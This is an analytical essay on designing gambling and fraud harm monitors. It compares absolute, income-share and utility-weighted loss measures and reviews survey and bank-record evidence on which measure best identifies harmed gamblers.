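The obvious fix is to divide the loss by discretionary income. Dan has lost 100% of his. If Carol's essential costs are £4,000, she has lost £3,000 of the £6,000 she has left after them, or 50%, so Dan's loss again ranks as more serious than hers.

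Sira Consulting compared three ways of setting a monthly limit along these lines. One subtracts a person's actual costs from their income, using bank records, and keeps back another 10% of income for emergencies. Another allows a flat 30% of income. The last uses a graded share, which rises from 7% for incomes below about €1,400 to 45% for those above about €5,400. The flat and graded versions also add a small return on savings. Applied to four invented people, they give these limits:

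| Person | Net monthly income | Actual costs | Flat 30% | Graded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ton, 74, pensioner with a partner | €1,150 | €70 | €349 | €85 |
| Mees, 22, works and studies | €1,200 | below zero | €362 | €86 |
| Nina, 35, nurse | €2,450 | €410 | €742 | €571 |
| Kenneth, 45, business owner | €4,200 | €1,680 | €1,302 | €1,596 |

The flat 30% is too high for some people and too low for others. It lets Ton gamble five times what he can spare, and it limits Kenneth to well below what he could afford. Mees has €60 a month left after essential costs and before saving, yet the flat rule would let him gamble €362. The graded share does much better for all four and needs no information beyond income. It still overestimates what Nina can spare by about €160, because her costs are high for someone with her pay.

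Sira Consulting recommends the version based on actual costs. It would be the most accurate, and customers wouldn't have to collect documents, but it would take the most work to build and run, and customers would have to give access to their bank records. Gambling companies told the researchers that few customers are willing to take any affordability test. The companies have an interest in saying this, but the growth of illegal sites makes it somewhat more credible.

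### What health costs and fuel bills teach

Health economists have argued about the same problem for decades. The United Nations used to track "catastrophic" health spending by counting people whose households spent more than 10% of their total budget on health, with 25% as a stricter threshold. But a rich family can pass 10% by paying for private surgery without giving up anything important, while a poor family may have to skip meals after spending 5%.

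Researchers at the World Health Organization therefore developed a measure based on capacity to pay, meaning what a household has left after its basic needs. They usually set the threshold at 40% of this amount. The UN revised its indicator similarly in 2025. It now counts households whose out-of-pocket health payments exceed 40% of their discretionary budget, which is their total budget minus a poverty line that varies with a country's standard of living. A household at or below the line has no discretionary budget, so any such payment counts.

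The UN subtracts a standard amount for basic needs rather than each family's real costs. Suppose that amount is £700 a month, which is £200 less than Dan's real costs. By this measure, Dan has a discretionary budget of £300, and his £100 loss is 33% of it. Carol's budget is £9,300, and her loss is 32% of it. The percentages are almost equal, although Dan can't pay for anything more this month and Carol can.

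Actual costs have the opposite fault. If Carol commits £9,900 a month to a mortgage, school fees and two car leases, she has £100 to spare, just like Dan, even though she could cut back and he has little room to. A standard amount is fairer for deciding who deserves public money. But actual costs are still the better choice for a monitor that has to act this month, because Carol's mortgage payment is due whether or not she chose a large house.

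Britain's fuel poverty measure shows the risk of keeping a simple ratio for too long. From 2001, official policy counted a household as fuel poor if it would need to spend more than 10% of its income to keep its home warm. That threshold was roughly twice the share of income that a typical household spent on fuel in 1988. Like the Dutch 30%, it was based on spending at one point in time and stayed the same as prices changed.

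John Hills, an economist who reviewed the measure for the government, found that it swung too much with energy prices and included well-off people in large, draughty houses. England dropped the 10% rule in 2013. The replacement counted a household if its necessary fuel costs were above the median and paying them would leave it below the poverty line. In 2021 the government replaced the cost test with a test of the home's energy efficiency but kept the poverty-line test. Wales kept the 10% rule, and Scotland kept a version of it that also requires the household to have too little left for an acceptable standard of living.

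Scotland's solution would suit a harm monitor well. The share shows that gambling is taking up a large part of someone's money, and the second condition requires that the loss leaves them short of money. Carol would meet the first condition but not the second. Dan's £100 loss could still be missed if the share were set at 30%, so the designer would have to set it low and rely on the second condition to remove false alarms.

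### Savings, debts and other people's money

Ratios become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. If Dan's rent rises by £90, he has £10 a month to spare, and a £20 bet is 200% of that. If his rent rises by another £20, he is £10 short each month, and the ratio is negative and meaningless. The monitor can avoid this problem by subtracting costs and the loss from income and checking whether the remainder is enough to live on.

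Even then, income can be a poor measure of a person's means. In the poorest tenth of Dutch households, average spending in 2020 was €1,608 a month, although none of them had an income above about €1,392. Some were presumably going into debt, but others were students with help from their parents, or people living on savings.

If a pensioner with an income of €1,150 a month and €200,000 in the bank loses €700 a month, she loses 61% of her income but would use up only about 4% of her savings in a year. In its 2025 guidance, the Kansspelautoriteit praised companies that counted 5% of a customer's savings, spread over 12 months, which would have added about €833 to her monthly limit of €345. But in 2026 it told companies to leave savings out, because savings are finite. It also treats gambling away more than 30% of one's savings as a warning sign in itself.

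The newer position is safer for most people, since a compulsive gambler can empty a savings account in a night. It is hard on the pensioner, who is in no danger and may go to an illegal site instead. Sira Consulting also leaves savings out of its main design, but it suspects that there are few people like her and suggests that they might get an exception. That seems right for a monitor that blocks payments, which should give her a way to show her savings. A monitor that only sends a message can ignore savings without doing much damage.

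A trigger based on income can also miss people in debt. A customer can keep gambling at 10% of income while borrowing to pay the rent. Sira Consulting's design would reject anyone with registered arrears before any income check. However, the Dutch credit register doesn't cover tax arrears or loans from family, so some people in serious financial trouble would pass.

Households are the hardest case because one person's gambling losses may fall on several people. The Canadian guideline uses the household's income. The Dutch regulator uses only the gambler's income and treats an offer of a partner's payslip as a warning sign. This protects the partner's wages but ignores who depends on the gambler's. A parent who supports three children on €4,000 a month gets the same €1,200 trigger as someone with the same pay and no dependants.

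Using actual costs solves part of this problem, because food and housing bills reflect the cost of children. Errors in a table of percentages can go unnoticed. Sira Consulting based its graded shares on the spending of whole households, then applied them to one person's income. Ton gets 7% because his €1,150 is treated as the income of a very poor household, but he and his partner together have €2,300, which would put them at 23%. Half of that allowance would be about €265 a month, while his actual costs leave him €70. His 7% limit is sensible only because the calculation understates his household's income.

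## Weighting a loss by its effect on welfare

A trigger set as a share of income treats a 10% loss as equally serious for Ann, who has £1,000 a month after tax, and for Carol, who has £10,000. That may be wrong, because Carol can live very comfortably on £9,000 while Ann may struggle on £900. With a utility-weighted measure, the designer can decide how much more a given sum matters to a poorer person by choosing one number, the elasticity η (eta), which sets how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises.

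### Bernoulli's lottery ticket

Daniel Bernoulli published this idea in 1738, in a paper later translated from Latin as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). He imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thought the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket's value therefore depends on how rich its holder is.

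Bernoulli proposed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, so someone with twice the fortune benefits half as much from an extra ducat. Adding up these small benefits produces a logarithmic curve, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly.

On this curve, even a fair bet does harm. Suppose a man with 100 ducats stakes 50 on the toss of a coin. He will end up with either 50 or 150, which is worth as much to him as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, for certain. He is therefore about 13 ducats worse off as soon as he makes the bet. A man with 200 ducats making the same bet is only about 6 worse off. Bernoulli concluded that a gambler is more imprudent the larger the share of his fortune he stakes. His example has no house edge, so it leaves out the money that customers of a real gambling company lose on average.

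### One formula for the three measures

Economists now use a more general curve. If *y* is a person's income, their utility (a number that stands for their welfare) is

u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln y when η = 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. The harm from losing a sum *L* is the fall in utility:

harm = u(y) − u(y − L)

The value of one extra pound is the slope of this curve, 1/y^η. Doubling someone's income therefore divides the value of a pound by 2^η, which is 2 when η is 1 and about 2.5 when η is 1.3.

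The absolute measure is the case where η is 0. Then u(y) is *y*, and the harm is *L* whoever loses it. When η is 1, which is Bernoulli's curve, the harm is −ln(1 − L/y). This depends only on the share of income lost, so it ranks losses in the same order as the proportional measure. However, a 40% loss is 12.5 times as bad as a 4% loss on Bernoulli's curve, and ten times as bad on the proportional measure. When η is above 1, the same percentage loss is worse for the poorer person. When η is 1.3, for example, losing 10% of income harms Ann about twice as much as it harms Carol.

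The next table applies the formula to the £400 that Ann, Bill and Carol each lost. Bill has £2,500 a month. Carol's loss counts as 1 in each row.

| η | Ann (£1,000) | Bill (£2,500) | Carol (£10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 27 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 160 | 18 | 1 |

Equal losses rank in the same order for every η above zero, so a monitor that only ranks equal losses doesn't need an exact value. It needs one when the losses differ in size. Suppose an analyst has time for one case, and Ann stands to lose £100. At η = 1, that is as bad as Carol losing £1,000. If Carol stands to lose £1,800, the analyst should put her first at η = 1 but put Ann first at η = 1.3.

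The figures also depend on the period over which income is measured. Over a year, £400 is 3.3% of Ann's income, and at η = 1.3 her loss weighs about 20 times Carol's instead of 27. The yearly figure suits someone who can use savings to spread the loss over many months, while the monthly figure is more accurate for someone who has to absorb it before the next payday.

### A shortcut for small losses

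For small losses there is a simpler method. The monitor multiplies the loss by a weight:

weight = (reference income / income)^η

If the reference income is Bill's £2,500 and η is 1.3, Ann's weight is 3.29, Bill's is 1 and Carol's is 0.165. A loss of £100 then counts as about £329 for Ann, £100 for Bill and £16.50 for Carol. The measure is easy to explain to a reviewer because each result is the loss to Bill that would do the same harm.

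The shortcut understates large losses because it gives every pound lost the same weight as the first. When Ann has lost almost £400, she has just over £600 left, and each further pound counts as about £6.40. The full formula puts her £400 loss at £1,817, while the shortcut gives £1,316. For Carol, the two methods differ by less than £2.

In fraud detection, the weight changes which payments a bank should investigate. Suppose an investigation costs £10. Under Höppner and colleagues' unweighted rule, the bank should investigate a £50 payment if the estimated probability of fraud is above 20%, and a £400 payment if it is above 2.5%. If the bank multiplies the amount by the customer's weight, the threshold falls to 6% for Ann's £50 payment and rises to 15% for Carol's £400 payment. The bank would never investigate a £50 payment from Carol, because the £10 cost is more than the weighted loss even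 if fraud is certain.

### A trigger for each income

The same formula gives each person a trigger at which the harm is equal. The designer chooses a trigger for one person, works out the fall in utility *k* that it causes, and then solves u(y) − u(y − L) = k for everyone else:

L = y − [y^(1−η) − (1−η)k]^(1/(1−η)), or L = y(1 − e^(−k)) when η = 1

Suppose the British £150 trigger for a vulnerability check is right for Bill. The triggers for the other two are:

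| η | Ann | Bill | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £150 | £150 | £150 |
| 1 | £60 | £150 | £600 |
| 1.3 | £46 | £150 | £891 |
| 1.5 | £39 | £150 | £1,148 |

At η = 1 everyone's trigger is 6% of income. At η = 1.3 it is 4.6% for Ann and 8.9% for Carol, so the allowed share rises with income. Sira Consulting's graded share for Dutch gamblers rises much faster. Matching it would take an η of roughly 3, higher than any of the British estimates. This is probably because Sira based its shares on what people have left after essentials. The formula so far leaves out essentials, and treats Ann's first £850 as money she could do without at some loss of welfare.

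### Adding a subsistence level

The designer can correct this by subtracting a subsistence level *s* from income before calculating utility, so that only the money above it counts:

u(y) = (y − s)^(1−η) / (1−η)

Like the measures based on discretionary income, this accounts for people whose committed costs leave them almost nothing to lose. If *s* is £700 a month, Ann has £300 above it, Bill £1,800 and Carol £9,300. At η = 1.3, a £100 loss by Ann has a weight of about 10 instead of 3.3.

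Just above the subsistence level, the weights become absurd. Someone with £701 a month has a weight of about 17,000, so the monitor would rank their loss of a penny above Bill's loss of £150. Someone with £702 has a weight of about 6,900, so an error of £1 on a payslip could more than double the estimated harm. Below £700 the formula is undefined. It can't score a loss of £400 that leaves Ann with £600, although the monitor ought to catch just this sort of loss.

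A cap on the weight fixes the first problem. With a cap of 10, everyone below about £1,006 a month gets the same weight, and small errors in their income no longer affect it. No theory gives the right cap, but it should be lower when the monitor's income figures are unreliable. The designer needs a separate rule for losses that push someone below subsistence, such as checking every such loss above a small sum.

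The version without a subsistence level also needs a cap, for anyone with a very low recorded income. A student who lives on money from their parents and earns £50 a month would get a weight of about 160. The formula also doesn't work when people lose more than they earn, as one of the customers in the White Paper apparently did.

Bernoulli avoided part of this difficulty by counting as wealth everything that can satisfy a want, including the ability to earn. In his example, a beggar who makes 10 ducats a year would refuse 50 ducats to give up begging. If the beggar would accept 100, Bernoulli counted his wealth as 100 ducats. By this definition, everyone alive has some wealth. A monitor can't observe wealth of this kind, but the principle is right. The student's means include the parents' support, and the weight should reflect that.

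### How economists estimate η

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, collect the main British estimates:

| Evidence | Estimate of η |
|---|---|
| Reported life satisfaction at different incomes | 1.32 |
| The current tax schedule | 1.52 |
| Tax schedules from 1949 to 2010 | 1.57 |
| How consumption responds to interest rates | 1.58 |
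| How much insurance people buy | 2.19 |

The tax method assumes that the tax system asks each taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If *T* is the tax on an income of *y*, then u(y) − u(y − T) is the same for everyone. From this it follows that

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

An overall tax rate of 20% of income, with 30% on the last pound, implies an η of 1.6. A flat tax implies 1. The assumption behind these figures uses the same equation as the triggers, with the tax in place of the loss, so a designer who takes η from the tax schedule is in effect setting triggers in proportion to the tax Parliament charges at each income.

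Freeman and Groom point out, however, that tax schedules also reflect the need for revenue, worries about work incentives and political bargaining. The insurance estimate has problems too, since people may buy insurance because they misunderstand the risk or the contract. Combining the estimates gives about 1.53, but that assumes people have the same attitude to risk as they do to spending over time and to inequality.

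The life-satisfaction estimate is the most relevant to a harm monitor because it concerns how money affects people's welfare rather than what they buy or vote for. It is also one of the less precise estimates, with a margin of error that includes 1. It compares people who have lived on different incomes, perhaps for years, so it may miss some of the distress of a sudden loss.

Experts' recommendations vary about as much as the estimates from data. In one survey of economists that the review cites, the average recommendation was 1.35 and the median was 1. In the review's own survey of experts, the median was 1.4.

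### What governments use

*The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British government's official guide to judging whether a proposal is worth the money, uses the shortcut weight with an exponent of 1.3. The reference income is the national median, and the other income is the median of the group that gains or loses. Officials must show the weighted result next to the unweighted one. A bank could likewise record both figures with each alert, so that an auditor can see when the weight changed the decision.

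The Treasury weights groups rather than individuals, so it largely avoids the extreme weights that arise when income is near zero. An individual's recorded income can be almost nothing, but a poor group's median income is usually still a reasonable living income.

The Treasury also needs η to compare benefits now with benefits to a richer society later. The February edition of *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026) used a value of 1.0 for this, so the Treasury was using two values at once, though one was for inequality between people and the other for inequality between dates. In the summary of their review, Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both, from a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. They defend the common value as a simplification rather than a finding. In November 2026, the Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University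 of York (2026), where Freeman works. For a monitor, the choice between 1.3 and 1.25 hardly matters, as it changes the weighted value of Ann's £100 loss from £329 to £314.

The United States moved towards weighting and then away from it. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide for agencies assessing regulations, to allow them to weight costs and benefits with an elasticity of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe how effects fall on different groups but gives no weights. The change was part of a wider order on deregulation and was not based on new evidence about η. Some American researchers still favour weighting. Equitable Growth argues in *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* that weighting is feasible for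 many federal agencies and corrects a bias against people on low incomes.

### Greater harm or greater priority

A designer could give Ann's loss extra weight because losing £400 harms her more than it harms Carol. The designer could also hold that preventing a given amount of harm to Ann matters more morally because she is worse off to begin with. Philosophers call this second view prioritarianism, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed it in detail as a basis for public policy.

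The falling value of money and priority for the worse off can produce the same weights. Freeman and Groom show that the total elasticity is the sum of two parts, one for how fast the value of money falls as people get richer and one for how much less society values a gain in welfare to people who are already well off. If money follows Bernoulli's curve, with an elasticity of 1, and society adds 0.3 for priority, the total is 1.3. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell this from an elasticity of 1.3 with no priority.

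Weighting a loss by its effect on welfare differs from prioritarianism when people are badly off for reasons other than money. Suppose two customers each have £2,500 a month and each lose £100, but one is in constant pain. If the pain doesn't change what £100 can do for them, the loss harms them equally. A prioritarian would still protect the customer in pain first, because that customer is worse off.

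A harm monitor's estimate of harm should include only the effect on the person's welfare, not any priority for the worse off, because the welfare effect is a factual matter that researchers can test and correct. The tax estimates are a poor guide to it, since Parliament may tax the rich more heavily for either reason. The life-satisfaction estimate of 1.32 doesn't include any such priority, so it supports the Treasury's figure on grounds of harm alone. If a bank or regulator also wants to put the worse off first, it can do so openly when it decides the order of the queue.

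### The view that a dollar is a dollar

The American economist Arnold Harberger is the best-known opponent of weights. In 1971 he proposed that analysts should normally add up costs and benefits regardless of who receives them, and in 1978 he argued that weights could justify very wasteful ways of helping poor people.

Economists picture a transfer from rich to poor as water carried in a leaky bucket, and ask how much can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. If one person is twice as rich as the other, Freeman and Groom put the limit at 50% when η is 1, 58% when it is 1.25 and 75% when it is 2. Carol is ten times as rich as Ann, so at η = 1.3, moving a small sum from Carol to Ann would be worthwhile even if 95% of it disappeared on the way. Many people who care about poverty would hesitate to accept that much waste.

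A harm monitor can waste money much as a transfer from Carol to Ann can, though it doesn't move money between them. Saving Ann's £100 instead of Carol's £1,800 leaves the two of them £1,700 poorer in total than saving Carol's would have. If the bank has to refund both customers' losses, saving Ann's £100 is plainly the wrong choice, because neither customer bears the loss in the end. The bank should then use the absolute measure to minimise its total refunds, and count separately any harm that refunds don't repair.

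A loss should be weighted according to who finally bears it. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026) discusses the same issue for transport projects, whose benefits can pass from one market to another. A new railway might raise rents nearby, so that landlords gain more than the tenants who ride on it. If Ann is defrauded and gets a full refund, she is left with the wait and the worry. If her bank withholds the £100 excess that British rules allow, she also loses that £100, which should get her full weight.

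When victims do bear their own losses, Harberger's position is harder to defend. Treating every pound as equal means setting η to zero, which is far outside the evidence. Some economists defend unweighted sums on the grounds that gains and losses even out over many decisions. That may be true of roads and regulations in different places, but it isn't true of a monitor with an absolute trigger, because the same poor customers' losses fall below the trigger every month.

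### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should help the poor through income tax and design other legal rules to maximise total wealth. They reasoned that a legal rule favouring people on low incomes discourages work, as a tax does, but unlike a tax it also distorts the behaviour it governs.

This is a strong argument against using a bank's fraud system to make incomes more equal. But a weighted monitor is meant to find the losses that hurt most. The tax system can't do that, because Ann and a neighbour who earns the same pay the same tax, even if a thief took £400 from Ann last week. It also seems very unlikely that anyone would turn down a pay rise to get quicker attention from a fraud analyst.

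Kaplow and Shavell's argument is stronger when protection is expensive and all customers pay for it. If a bank doubled its staff of analysts to catch £50 frauds against poorer customers, and charged everyone higher fees, those customers might prefer the money to the extra protection.

### Comparing different people

Lionel Robbins, a British economist, argued in the 1930s that no observation can show that one person gets more satisfaction from a sum of money than another does. Bernoulli had already accepted that a ducat means more to some rich men than many ducats mean to poorer but more generous ones. He set this difficulty aside by considering a single person at different levels of wealth, so his curve doesn't by itself justify comparing Ann with Carol.

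But a monitor can't avoid the comparison. If two alerts arrive and an analyst can read only one, any rule for choosing between them puts one person's loss ahead of the other's. Ranking by pounds also does this, but without using any information about the people. The weight only has to be right on average to be useful, and life-satisfaction surveys give some evidence that it is.

Averages hide differences between people on the same income. Bernoulli described a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and who may value a gain more than a poorer man does. He thought such cases extremely rare. They are common among bank customers, since anyone who is £50 short of the rent is in a similar position for a few days each month. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the value of money as changing smoothly with wealth, when a small sum can decide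 whether the customer is able to pay the rent.

Some differences are easy to include. HM Treasury tells officials to adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children before applying weights. On one widely used scale, a parent with three young children needs 1.9 times the income of a single adult to live equally well. At η = 1.3, a small loss to that parent would count 2.3 times as much as the same loss to a single adult with the same pay.

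Health is harder to account for. The French economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed using a person's "equivalent income", the income that would leave them just as well off if they were healthy. Suppose Bill is ill and would give up £900 of his £2,500 a month to be well. His equivalent income is £1,600, and if the monitor puts that figure into the weight formula, his £100 loss counts as about £179. This measure reflects people's own views about what matters in their lives, but a bank would have to ask customers about their illnesses to use it, and few would welcome the question.

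The remaining dispute is about the value of η, and it matters less than it first appears. As η rises from 1 to 1.5, the plausible range, the trigger for Ann that matches Bill's £150 falls from £60 to £39. A £150 trigger is far too high for her throughout that range, so uncertainty about η is a poor reason for setting it to zero. Carol's matching trigger varies much more, from £600 to £1,148, so a designer has more reason to be cautious about ignoring her losses than about lowering Ann's trigger. An error in income can matter as much as the choice of η. If the monitor underestimates someone's income by 20%, the weight on their losses is a third too high at η = 1.3.

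### When the protected person pays

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has pointed out that protection can hurt poor people if they have to pay for it themselves. A rule that makes them buy more safety than they want leaves them with less to spend on things they need more. Many of the burdens of a harm monitor fall on the person it protects. Ann loses time when a gambling company questions her, and if a bank wrongly blocks her rent payment, she may have to pay a late fee. At her weight, a £20 fee counts as about £66.

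This changes the rule for when to act. Let *s* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount, *f* the cost to the customer of a false alarm, and *w* the customer's weight. The bank should step in when

s × w × A > (1 − s) × w × f

If Ann bears both the loss and the cost of a mistake, the same welfare weight applies to both and cancels out, so the bank should act at the same level of suspicion whether she is rich or poor. The weight matters only when someone else, such as the bank that employs the analyst, pays part of the cost.

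The gap between the triggers in the earlier table is therefore too wide for some responses. A £46 trigger for Ann makes sense if it starts a silent check of public records, which places almost no burden on her. If it starts a demand for payslips or a block on deposits, the protection takes up her time or limits her freedom, and her poverty alone doesn't justify a trigger so much lower than Bill's.

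## Testing which measure finds the people who are harmed

The welfare formula implies that losing £400 hurts Ann, on £1,000 a month, far more than it hurts Carol, on £10,000. If that is true of real gamblers, a monitor that uses people's incomes should be better at finding the harmed ones than a monitor that uses only the size of their losses. Researchers can check this because several surveys record what each person spends, what they earn and how gambling has affected them.

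### A tie in Australia

Dowling, Youssef and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits*, tested both measures on telephone surveys from Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT). They classed gamblers as harmed if they reported at least two of seven bad consequences from the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). By this definition, 3.7% of gamblers were harmed in Tasmania and 3.5% in the ACT. For each measure, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which shows how well the measure separates harmed gamblers from the rest, and the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity against specificity.

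| Measure | Place | Gamblers | AUC (95% interval) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | Tasmania | 5,498 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | A$615 |
| Yearly spending | ACT | 1,157 | 0.84 (0.78–0.91) | A$380 |
| Share of gross personal income | Tasmania | 4,954 | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 1.68% |
| Share of gross personal income | ACT | 1,014 | 0.85 (0.77–0.92) | 0.83% |

Spending is 0.02 ahead in Tasmania and 0.01 behind in the ACT, and both gaps are much smaller than the width of the intervals. These figures provide no evidence that dividing by income improves the ranking.

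The follow-up data seem to favour the income limit. Dowling and colleagues used data on 2,027 Tasmanians first interviewed in 2011, of whom 1,039 answered again in 2013 and 820 in 2014. People who started above the A$615 limit had 14 times the odds of harm in 2013, and those who started above the limit of 1.68% of income had 15 times. By 2014 the money limit no longer predicted harm reliably (3.5 times the odds, interval 0.6 to 22), but the income limit still did (21 times, interval 4.6 to 98).

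That difference is not strong evidence, because the two intervals for 2014 overlap between 4.6 and 22, and only about 34 people in that year's sample scored 3 or more on the PGSI. The two limits were also never compared in one model. When Dowling and colleagues tested several limits together to see which predicted harm independently, they left out the share of income because it overlapped too closely with spending.

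The same overlap probably explains the tie. Gambling spending varies far more than income does. In the Tasmanian figures, some people spend under A$154 a year and others spend over A$24,600, while most incomes lie within a factor of ten or so. Someone who spends A$5,000 also spends a larger share of their income than someone who spends A$50, unless they earn at least a hundred times as much. The AUC averages over every pair of a harmed and an unharmed gambler, and money and share rank most of those pairs the same way. The rankings differ for people like Ann and Carol, who lose similar sums on very different incomes, but such pairs have little effect on the average.

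The income data were also poor. The surveys recorded income in broad bands, and the samples shrink by 10% and 12% when the calculation requires income. Errors in income would lower the proportional measure's score but not the absolute measure's, so the proportional measure may do better than a tie at a bank with accurate income data.

### The same sum at different incomes

A better test is to split gamblers by income and see whether harm sets in at different sums. Langeland and colleagues did this with their 14,630 Norwegian gamblers. For each income band, they chose the yearly spending cut-off that best balanced sensitivity against precision. The table adds each cut-off as a share of the band's midpoint income. The top band has no upper limit, so its shares are maximums.

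| Income before tax (kroner) | Gamblers | Scoring 3 or more | Cut-off for 3 or more | Cut-off for 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200,000 | 2,190 | 10.4% | 4,683 (4.7%) | 23,300 (23%) |
| 200,000 to 399,999 | 4,273 | 5.5% | 13,778 (4.6%) | 41,924 (14%) |
| 400,000 to 499,999 (599,999 in the 2019 survey) | 3,749 | 3.8% | 26,421 (5.3–5.9%) | 31,963 (6–7%) |
| Above that | 4,418 | 2.7% | 27,821 (at most 5.6%) | 45,585 (at most 9%) |

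The cut-off for moderate risk (a PGSI score of 3 or more) rises sixfold from the poorest group to the richest but stays near 5% of income in every group. This is close to what a proportional measure predicts and corresponds to an η of about 1.

The pattern is much weaker for problem gambling (a score of 8 or more). The cut-off only doubles across the income groups, and it drops from the second group to the third. As a share of income, it falls from 23% to under 10%. An η of about 0.4 or less would produce a rise that small, which puts severe harm nearer to the absolute measure than to the proportional one. Langeland and colleagues suggest that factors other than income matter more at this level, which is plausible because a person who can't stop gambling will get into trouble on almost any salary.

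These sums are approximate. People reported their spending on each game in wide ranges, and the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint and counted anything above 25,000 kroner as 30,000. Because spending could take only a limited set of values, the problem-gambling cut-off for the second group is identical to the one for the whole sample. The richest group contained only 22 problem gamblers. Spending is also in 2021 prices, while the income bands date from the surveys of 2013, 2015 and 2019, so the true shares are probably a little lower.

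Adding up the four groups allows a fairer comparison between a trigger that depends on income and one that doesn't. The single trigger of 23,034 kroner flags about 174 of the 723 gamblers who score 3 or more, with 150 false alarms. The four income-specific triggers flag about 274, with 417 false alarms. Langeland and colleagues judge triggers by the F1 score, a kind of average of sensitivity and precision. The four triggers together reach 0.39, while the best possible single trigger reaches 0.33. Some of this gain arises because four fitted numbers will usually match the data better than one. About half of the four triggers' false alarms are in the poorest group, which makes up only 15% of the sample.

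The problem gambling figures are the most direct evidence that a given sum does more damage on a low income. Of the roughly 40 people in the poorest group who spent more than 23,300 kroner, 23 were problem gamblers, compared with eight of the roughly 36 people in the richest group who spent more than 45,585 kroner. Income may not fully explain the difference, since the poorest group, which earned under 200,000 kroner, probably includes many students and people out of work, who may be at higher risk for other reasons.

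### A yardstick that already contains means

These comparisons favor the proportional measure from the outset because the PGSI has a question about betting more than one can afford. Answering "almost always" to that question is enough to put someone in the moderate-risk category. The PGSI also has a question about whether gambling has caused financial problems for the household.

Losing money one can't spare is a large part of financial harm, and an index that ignored it would be worse than the PGSI. But because the PGSI takes such losses into account, nobody can use it as a neutral test of whether harm depends on means. Moore, Pryce and colleagues (2026) go further in *The association between gambling frequency and risk of harm*, arguing that the PGSI and similar scales contain many items about addiction and are better read as signs of risk than as measures of harm.

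Outcomes in bank records don't depend on how anyone words a question. Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, compared 31 outcomes, such as missed payments, unemployment and death, with the share of spending or income that customers of a large British bank gambled. Their main sample had 102,195 customers, and for the rarer events they followed 6.5 million people for over five years.

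Heavier gambling went with more trouble of almost every kind studied. After allowing for age, gender and income, customers who gambled 10% of their monthly spending were nearly twice as likely to miss a mortgage payment as those who gambled nothing, and 1.47% of them had a payday loan in the next month, compared with 0.97% of non-gamblers. Among women aged 44, 69 in 10,000 of those who gambled 30% of their money died within five years, compared with 50 in 10,000 of those who gambled nothing.

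Muggleton and colleagues don't claim that gambling caused all this. Illness or debt may lead people to gamble, and measuring the outcome a month later only partly deals with that, because most heavy gamblers were already gambling heavily the month before. A more basic problem for a designer choosing a measure is that the researchers showed that the share of money gambled is related to real damage, but never ran the same analysis with the sum in pounds. The two are closely correlated, so the sum might be related to damage about as strongly.

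One result counts against judging a loss by the victim's means. Zendle and Newall (2024), in *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm*, matched bank records to PGSI answers for 424 British gamblers. Those who scored 0 spent a net £16.41 a month on average, and those who scored 5 or more spent £208.91. Among people who scored above 0, income did not predict who scored higher. This seems to conflict with the idea that poorer gamblers suffer more from the same spending, although it resembles the Norwegian finding that income matters less once harm is severe. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because it had only 424 people and many of them scored 0.

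The same study casts doubt on net figures. Among people who already showed some risk, larger payments to gambling companies predicted a higher score, and so did larger withdrawals, but the difference between the two did not. *In search of lower risk gambling levels using behavioral data* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result among 35,753 customers of Norway's state gambling company. People who lost more than about €55 a month were more likely to report harm, but so were people who won more than that. A net measure makes someone who stakes thousands look safe while they are ahead, so the British triggers, which use net deposits, can overlook them.

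Jonsson and colleagues used the company's own records of spending instead of people's recollections, and net spending did badly, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.58. The total amount staked did better, at 0.64 to 0.68. Both are far below the 0.84 to 0.86 from the Australian surveys. The records cover only one company, and all the customers had chosen to take a test of their own gambling, so they may have differed less from one another than gamblers in general. Surveys may also make every measure of spending look more accurate than it is, because people who feel bad about their gambling may remember it as costing more. A monitor works from records, so a designer should expect results nearer to the Norwegian company's than to the Australian surveys'. The study had no data on income, so it couldn't test whether spending as a share of income would have done better.

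### Why most alerts are wrong

In a group of 10,000 gamblers with a 3.68% prevalence of harm, 368 people are harmed. The Tasmanian money limit of A$615 has a sensitivity of 0.78, so it flags 287 of them and misses 81. Its specificity is 0.77, so it also flags 23% of the 9,632 unharmed people, or 2,215. A monitor using this limit would raise about 2,500 alerts, and 11.5% of them would be correct.

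The income limit does no better, with 10.3% of its alerts correct in Tasmania and 10.5% in the ACT. A better measure would help, but so few alerts are correct mainly because harm is rare. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 28% of the limit's alerts would be correct in a group where 10.4% of people were harmed, as among the poorest Norwegians.

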